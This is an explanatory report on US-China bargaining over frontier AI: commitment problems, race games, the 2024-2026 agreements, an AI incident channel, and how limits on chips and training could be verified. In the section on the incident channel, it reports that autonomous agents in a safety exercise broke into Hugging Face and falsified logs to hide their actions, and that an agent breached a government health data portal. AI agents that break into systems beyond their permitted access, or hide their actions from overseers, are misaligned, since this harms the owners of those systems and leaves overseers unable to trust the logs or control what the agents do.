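# Great-power bargaining over frontier AI when commitments cannot be verified

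## What do states bargain over in frontier AI, and why do promises matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do that work, which takes large amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the models). Governments now bargain with one another over who may buy the chips, who may use the models, which precautions the builders take and how far armed forces may leave decisions to machines.

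The United States and China are the main parties because they have most of the capacity. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked processors that train and run AI, and China had 15 per cent. If either country refused a limit on frontier AI, much of the world's capacity would be left uncovered, and no third country has enough to make up for the gap.

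Compute became a concern for governments partly because chips are physical goods that they can stop at the border. Renting compute weakens that control, since a company can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. The Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Controlling access to finished models gives similar leverage. Segal warns that the leading companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

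Safety practice is an international concern because a developer that lost control of a vastly more capable system would endanger the rival country as well as its own, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Yet each government can regulate only the companies at home, not those abroad. Competition adds to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

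Neither the US nor the Chinese government builds most of these models itself, which complicates any promise it makes. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private US investment in 2024, and he notes that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do. A US president who promises restraint must therefore do so on behalf of companies whose work his officials only partly see. Segal writes that the Chinese Communist Party has more control over its companies, though their interests do not always match the state's.

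### Goods and promises

The two sides exchange some things immediately or almost immediately, such as a licence to buy chips, a shipment of minerals, or a tariff cut. The rest are promises about future conduct, such as limits on training new models, safety tests before release, or human control of weapons.

A single deal can mix terms that are easy to check with promises that are not. When US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, the United States agreed to lower tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, and China pledged in exchange to do more against the flow of fentanyl. Any importer can confirm a tariff cut, but it was much less clear what the pledge required, as The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) observed at the time. Promises about AI can be even harder to pin down, and customs records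 can't show whether an army is keeping them. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Some promises work almost like goods because the buyer notices when they are broken. For example, China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes as critical. The suspension, due to expire in late November 2026, was a promise about the future, but the buyer would notice if shipments stopped. It is harder to trade a good for a promise that the buyer cannot observe, because a state that ships chips first can no longer withhold them if the promise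 is broken.

### The bargaining range

Whether a deal is possible depends on what each side gets if talks fail, which bargaining theorists call its outside option. In the standard account, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all when war harms both sides and a settlement could spare them that harm.

His example has two players dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither will accept less than $30, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more. Those splits make up the bargaining range. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. If neither state likes or dislikes risk, both prefer any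 share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. The range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

In talks about AI, the outside option (what happens without a deal) is more often an unrestrained race than a war. A race is expensive, raises the risk of accidents, and creates the danger that a state which expects to lose will attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), discusses this last danger, including limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. A government that expects the race to go badly has more reason to make a deal.

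States can still fail to reach a deal that lies within the range. Fearon's first explanation is private information that each side has a motive to distort. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They cannot correct the mistake just by talking, since each gains from looking stronger than it is. Estimates of who leads in AI can be distorted for the same reason. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September 2026 Trump put the US lead over China at a year or more and added that some people said two. A president in the middle of negotiations has a strong motive to give a high figure.

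### The commitment problem

Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, matters more for AI because it operates even when both sides know all the facts. A deal would benefit both sides, but at least one would later have reason to break it. The other side foresees this and refuses.

A shift in power is enough to create a commitment problem. Suppose, in an illustration that follows the structure of Fearon's model, that two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. State A would win a war for the whole stream with a probability of 0.5 now and 0.7 from next year on, and fighting would reduce B's payoff by 1 and A's by some amount. An even split for ever gives each side 5. War now is worth 4 to B and less than 5 to A, so both prefer the split. But next year a war will be worth only 2 to B, and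 A can then cut B's share until B is barely willing to accept it. Even if A hands over the entire prize in the first year, B receives 1 now and later shares worth 1.8 today. That total of 2.8 is less than the 4 B expects from war now, so B does better to fight at once. A may sincerely want the even split, but B cannot rely on A's promise to keep it, because next year A will have the power and the motive to ask for more.

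Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A fast-growing lead in AI would be such a shift if it brought military or economic power. The goods being bargained over can also cause the shift. In an example Fearon discusses, Finland refused a Soviet demand in 1939 for some small Finnish islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, because the buyer can use them to build models that improve its position in the next negotiation.

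A promise can fail because nobody detects the breach, or because the injured side detects it and can do nothing. Verification is how one party gets evidence that another is keeping a commitment, and enforcement is what happens after someone finds a breach. A commitment is unverifiable if the other side could not detect a breach reliably, or could not detect it in time to respond. Better inspection does not fix weak enforcement. Fearon argues that before the First World War, Russia could not have credibly promised Austria-Hungary to hold back in the Balkans. Monitoring would have been difficult, but he sets that aside. Once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy even if it could see the change clearly.

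### Four payoffs and two games

In the simplest version of the choice, each of two states either restrains its AI development or races ahead. This gives each state four possible outcomes, labeled below with letters that keep the same meaning throughout. (R stands for a mutual race, although many textbooks use it for the reward of mutual cooperation.) The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

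| Payoff | What happens | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | I advance while you restrain | 4 | 3 |
| C | Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| R | Both race | 2 | 2 |
| S | I restrain while you advance | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, a state's best outcome is to race while its rival holds back (T = 4), followed by mutual restraint (C = 3), mutual racing (R = 2), and holding back while its rival races (S = 1). Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A bare promise doesn't change this, because each state would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

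In the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, C > T and R > S. Each state prefers to restrain if the other does, and to race if the other races. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race can last once both states expect it. To choose restraint, each state needs enough confidence that the other will do the same.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls it a prisoners' dilemma. In the paper's model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety becomes less secure. The result depends heavily on this definition of security, which has no term for an accident that harms both countries.

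Including the risk of an accident can change the answer. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states face an assurance game, because a race carries such risks of war, lost control and domestic upheaval that neither state would want superintelligence if it trusted the other to abstain. In one of its examples, a US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds such a system. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A self-interested government would therefore build. If the chance of China building one fell below 10 per cent, the same government would abstain, leaving aside any benefit from owning the system.

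Fearon's article on war raises an objection to this view. He doubted that two states would have much trouble with a stag hunt, because they should be able to solve it by talking. If Washington and Beijing both ranked mutual restraint first, and each knew that the other did, they ought to reach a settlement fairly easily. Continued racing would suggest either that one of them would rather race while the other holds back than have both hold back, or that neither can tell how the other ranks these outcomes.

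Roussel and colleagues argue that the game states are playing depends on how much governments fear a catastrophe. Their model, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. It then varies the harm a disaster would do, the gap between the two states and the size of the winner's prize. When the feared harm is high enough, both states pause. When it is low, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels, they may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited at present but growing. Much of their evidence for this growth comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what Trump and Xi believe.

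A gloomier possibility is that both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which leaves them nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used such payoffs in each round, giving each player 2 if both developed unsafely and 1 if both developed safely. But unsafe play carried a risk of losing everything that grew over the race. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, while two who never did could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore gave both players a higher expected score once the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent. The experiment is idealised, but it shows that whether mutual restraint is better for both sides can depend on a single risk estimate, which governments have no agreed way to make.

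*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questioned whether states were racing at all, citing modest government investment, the movement of talent between countries and the free release of many leading models. It also warned that a state which assumes its rival is racing may provoke the race it fears. Trump's insistence in September 2026 that the United States would not slow down is evidence of at least an intention to race.

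### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Some deals fail even though both sides would gain and neither plans to cheat, because governments may care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with the rival. The formula from Catalini and colleagues can express this if we replace AI capability with gains from a deal. Suppose a deal gives A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 4, and A subtracts *w* times B's gain from its own. The deal is then worth 3 − 4*w* to A. At *w* = 0.5 it is worth 1, and A accepts. Once *w* exceeds 0.75, the value is negative and A rejects the deal, even though it would have gained 3.

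A different split can sometimes make the deal acceptable to both states. If both use a weight of 0.8 and divide the same total evenly, each gains 3.5 and values the deal at 0.7. At a weight of 1, no split works, because any increase in one side's score lowers the other's by the same amount. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) finds this zero-sum thinking in security competition, where governments focus more on their position relative to opponents than on their absolute strength.

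Trump gave a plain version of this reasoning after the September summit, when he explained why he did not want to integrate AI work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." At a weight of 1, a government would care only about its lead and see no value in preventing an accident that hurt both countries equally. It is hard to believe that any government thinks this way about every issue, and rivals who guard their lead in chips and models may still find safety easier to discuss.

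## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the US and Chinese presidents made a pledge about nuclear weapons, struck a trade truce that covered minerals, and set up talks on AI. US officials say the two leaders also reached an understanding on military AI. The trade terms specified amounts and expiry dates, but the promises about AI left most details open.

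### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A few years earlier, serious defence officials in each capital had suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear button, writes R. David Edelman in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a set of short essays by scholars at Brookings, a US think tank. By his account, formal contact between the governments had largely stopped, so people outside government kept unofficial talks going through administrations of both US parties. Quiet diplomacy then sped up the work. The pledge surprised specialists because Beijing had long avoided any serious discussion of its nuclear posture.

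Edelman attributes the talks to a shared wish for some basic stability. Neither side gave up much by pledging to keep machines out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since a government that already wants this loses nothing by promising it. But neither could tell whether the other was keeping the pledge, because the evidence is in secret software and command procedures.

Even the scope of the pledge is uncertain. In the same collection, Patricia Kim describes it as a promise to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems altogether. That would rule out software that sifts satellite warnings or recommends a response, even if a person makes the final decision. The wording Edelman quotes would allow such software. Kim says implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric. There is no public way to tell whether either government has changed anything because of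 the pledge.

### Chips and minerals in 2025

The bargaining of 2025 was mostly about things both sides could count. Nvidia, the US company that designs many of the leading AI chips, had made a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within US limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which halted sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets. Rare earths are a group of metals that China largely controls and that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

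Each side could see whether the other had done what it promised. Washington granted licences for the H20 after withholding them for months, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, so Chinese industry received fewer than the licences allowed.

That autumn the two governments made a larger exchange of the same kind. China announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports in early October, then agreed to suspend them for a year when Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. The United States cut tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The truce has since been extended, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the new expiry date as 10 January 2027.

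China's promise at the same meeting to do more against fentanyl is harder to assess. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump claimed a 97 per cent fall in fentanyl entering the United States by sea and presented it as a major result of cooperation with China. The figure covers only one route and, even if it is right, measures what reached the United States rather than what Chinese officials did.

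In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

### From Beijing to Washington

The clearest product of Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing was a Board of Trade. This joint body is supposed to choose tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, limited to goods that neither government considers sensitive. It has moved slowly, holding its first meeting, by video, only on 13 November. NDTV reported that the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit six days later still gave no start date for the cuts.

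The Beijing summit's contribution on AI is less clear. The Straits Times credits the May and September meetings jointly with producing an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. The two sides held formal talks in September. China Daily published *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, on 21 September, a few days before Xi and Trump met in Washington.

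China's commerce ministry called these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the September session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. They agreed to create a channel for major incidents and to hold another round before the end of the year.

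The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also in charge of the AI talks. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Having the same people handle both subjects makes it easier to trade an AI promise for a tariff cut, but it could also let a trade dispute interrupt the safety talks.

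At their Washington summit, the two presidents endorsed an AI incident channel and an AI dialogue, but their governments described them differently. China's foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls them a channel for "SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

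The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" in its own account of the summit, and Chinese state media used "AI" again when they reported Xi's remarks in November. Trump still told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked the new term. The name itself matters little, but the mismatch between Washington's announcement and Beijing's published statements is a reason to be careful with US announcements about matters that outsiders cannot check.

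In September, Washington and Beijing promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither accepted a limit on any model or chip. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, according to the US broadcaster VOA. He thought the dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

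### What the incident channel leaves open

The case for a warning channel comes partly from events earlier in 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if agents like these entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

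Neither government has explained which incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese website without causing damage would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

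Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, since a government that has ordered an attack does not want to report it. That government could use the channel to deny responsibility, but the other side would need a way to judge the denial.

It is just as unclear who would staff each end of the channel. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that this was one of the real questions. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Both governments would also need domestic rules that oblige the big AI companies to report serious incidents, because each government's promise to warn the other would depend on what its own developers tell it.

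Negotiators left the harder details for November. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September. According to its article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the next round should produce a common definition of a major risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian insists that the arrangement cannot remain a spoken agreement.

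Bessent repeated on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still named no staff for the channel and no steps to follow after an alert. An alert could therefore arrive without either government knowing whether it had to share technical evidence, shut down the system or only acknowledge the message.

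A government that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the other side has kept quiet, unless it discovers the incident itself. Political disputes can also close a channel. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful when tensions rise, though how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

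### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the US television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the major achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

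Xinhua's account is different. In the version carried by Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. This was a call from one leader, and it covered AI in general. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Chinese account did include a shared pledge to cooperate more on AI, but that could cover almost anything.

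The accounts do not contradict each other. The presidents may have agreed to what Bessent described, with Beijing choosing to publish something more general. Or Xi may have spoken in general terms that the US delegation took as a military commitment. A joint text would help settle the matter, but the military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders did, however, issue a written declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin that day that touched on nuclear risk.

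Bessent's statements could describe more than one promise. Besides his remark about "any military decisions", he told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require a person to take part even in a decision to strike a single truck, while the second would allow a commander to launch an operation and then let software choose its targets. The Czech report similarly asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack.

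An officer who confirms each attack is "involved" in the sense that Bessent described, but might contribute little if they approve every AI recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

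The Shenzhen understanding covers many more military decisions than the 2024 pledge, but its public record is weaker. Edelman could quote the words that Biden and Xi adopted in 2024, while anyone who wants to hold Xi to the newer promise has to rely on a US official's television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

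On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change of position for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". That objection might not extend to an arrangement between two governments, but Beijing has little evidence of what limits he would accept.

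### The November dialogue and the G20

Some of these gaps were on the agenda for the next round of the AI dialogue. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin on 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, still described the dialogue as set for that month and suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

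It is unclear whether officials met on 27 November or, if they did, what resulted. Beforehand, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no major breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could provide a basis for later ones.

The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December in Doral, near Miami. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting since May at the summit, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report that cites the Associated Press. The trade truce expires less than four weeks later, and a new US Congress takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that Democrats were signalling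 a push for stricter controls on high-end AI chips. Beijing therefore has to consider how long any promise from Trump about chips would last.

### Why has China bought so few H200 chips?

Washington can bargain with chips only if China wants them. US officials described H200 shipments as minimal in July 2026, and in November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese". He gave no number, but both descriptions suggest the December 2025 offer has led to few sales.

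Bessent's explanation is that Chinese companies are trying to build up their own chip industry. Ryan Hass made a related argument in the Brookings collection, that US export controls since 2022 had reduced Chinese firms' dependence on American products and prompted a national campaign for self-reliance. If he is right, each round of restrictions makes the next licence less valuable. Trump accepted part of this reasoning on 20 November, when he said that China would make chips itself if the United States did not sell them.

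Self-reliance cannot be the whole explanation if Bessent is also right that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Few companies would choose a much weaker domestic chip over the H200 without pressure from the state or some worry about the American product.

One such worry is that the supply could stop. Washington had already halted sales of the H20 once, and Trump said on 20 November that he would be fine with no chips going to China. A company that designs its systems around Nvidia's chips needs the licences to continue for years. This is also a commitment problem, but here the United States is the side whose promise is in doubt.

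American rules could also explain low shipments, because the licence requirement and the 25 per cent payment make the chips slower and more expensive to buy. They explain why few chips are delivered more easily than why few are ordered, although a company that expects a refusal or a high price may never place an order.

Chinese companies may also have had better options. They had been able to rent compute in overseas data centres, but the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November. If rented compute was replacing the H200, H200 orders should rise once the new limits take effect. If orders are low mainly because of Beijing's drive for self-reliance or fear of another cutoff, they should stay low.

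Until there are figures for licences, orders and deliveries, it is hard to choose between these explanations, which may all be partly true. Bessent is also not neutral. KJZZ describes him as more hawkish on China than Lutnick, who favours chip sales. Weak demand supports the hawks' case because it implies that tighter controls would cost American companies little.

China still seems interested in American technology, although it has ordered few H200s. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules of 16 November, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In the syndicated report that NDTV carried, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing seems to care more about preventing the next restriction than about buying an older chip. Washington could promise restraint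 on future controls in return for promises about AI, but China would have its own reasons to doubt Washington's promise.

### The commitments so far

| Date | Commitment | Can the other side see delivery? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No public evidence of compliance or breach |
| July 2025 | US: licences for the H20. China: exports of rare-earth magnets | Yes | The US reopened sales; Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
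| October 2025 | US: tariff cut. Both: suspension of some export controls | Yes | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | China: more action against fentanyl | Partly | Trump claims a 97 per cent fall in arrivals by sea |
| December 2025 | US: licences for the H200 | Yes | Minimal shipments in July 2026, few orders in November |
| May to September 2026 | Both: tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Yes | Board of Trade met on 13 November; no start date in the first accounts from Shenzhen |
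| September 2026 | Both: a dialogue on AI | Yes, whether it meets | Next round set for 27 November; outcome unknown |
| September 2026 | Both: a channel for AI incidents | Warnings sent, yes; warnings withheld, no | Staff, thresholds and duties still undefined in mid-November |
| November 2026 | Both, by the US account: a human involved in major military operations | No | No joint text and no explanation of monitoring by 28 November |
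| November 2026 | Both, by Trump's account: "joint guardrails" on AI | Unclear, since the content is unknown | No details announced |

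## Which promises on chips, models and safety can a rival check?

In the systems researchers have proposed for checking promises about AI, each state usually starts by reporting its chips and what it does with them, and its rival then checks the report. A state could cheat by lying about an activity it reports or by leaving an activity out. Omissions are harder to catch because inspectors do not know where to look.

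*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would check whether the chips did the work their operator declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the state has undeclared chips. A state that means to cheat will target the weakest check, so three strong checks do not make up for a weak one.

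### Chips and data centres

The number of chips in a declared building is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed each other in. A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the response times limit how far it can be from each server. This would not require a visit and might reveal only the chip's general region. But it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

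Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. China's campaign for self-reliance would gradually make this tracking harder, since more chips would come from factories that foreigners could enter only with Beijing's consent.

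Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has linked 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's data, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location. Epoch has identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

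Satellites can help a state find a rival's large data centres without the rival's permission. Above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a public study by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every site above that level in the sample and missed all of the smaller ones. This evidence comes from that study alone, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that a state actively hiding a site could keep even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s from being noticed.

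How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreed limit. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ in about a month but would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellite monitoring is therefore much more useful for verifying a high limit than a low one. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover those abilities, making it harder to verify by satellite.

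### The size and purpose of a training run

Inspectors can check a promise not to train above a certain size by auditing how a data centre uses its computing time, which a satellite image does not show. The operator declares every large job, and the inspectors confirm the declarations and work out whether enough time is left over for a forbidden run. They can test a declaration by repeating random pieces of the job on computers that both sides trust.

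Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for ninety days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that time, 1.08 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations at the rate assumed above. The inspectors could rule out a training run of 10²⁵ calculations at this site but not one of 10²⁴. A country with a hundred such sites would have a hundred times as much unexplained chip time, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model.

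Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that would make it harder to use chips for large training runs. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry written answers to customers but not the constant updates that a large training run requires. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

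The purpose of a run is harder to establish than its size. Measurements of power use may help distinguish training a model from serving customers, though a determined state could try to disguise one as the other. These measurements cannot show whether a model that has learned to write software will be used by a bank or a cyber command. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict the use of weapons data in training, but they note that narrow military models often need little compute. A system that monitors only large training runs would miss these small models.

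### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence because no single source is reliable enough for inspectors to depend on alone. Each source, if fully developed, should be able to answer all four questions, so inspectors could still use the others if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | The rival may not trust the chip's maker |
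| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Small violations can disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
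| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. Developing frontier AI has involved hundreds of employees at each company. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and automation will reduce how many people a project needs.

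Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials in data centres. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in November 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development.

Two years later, laboratory work has begun on some of the components. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 during training, serving customers and unrelated work, including training hidden within a job declared as serving customers. The test used real hardware, but it is still far from an inspection of a rival's data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network tap that would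 record a cluster's traffic for later checking.

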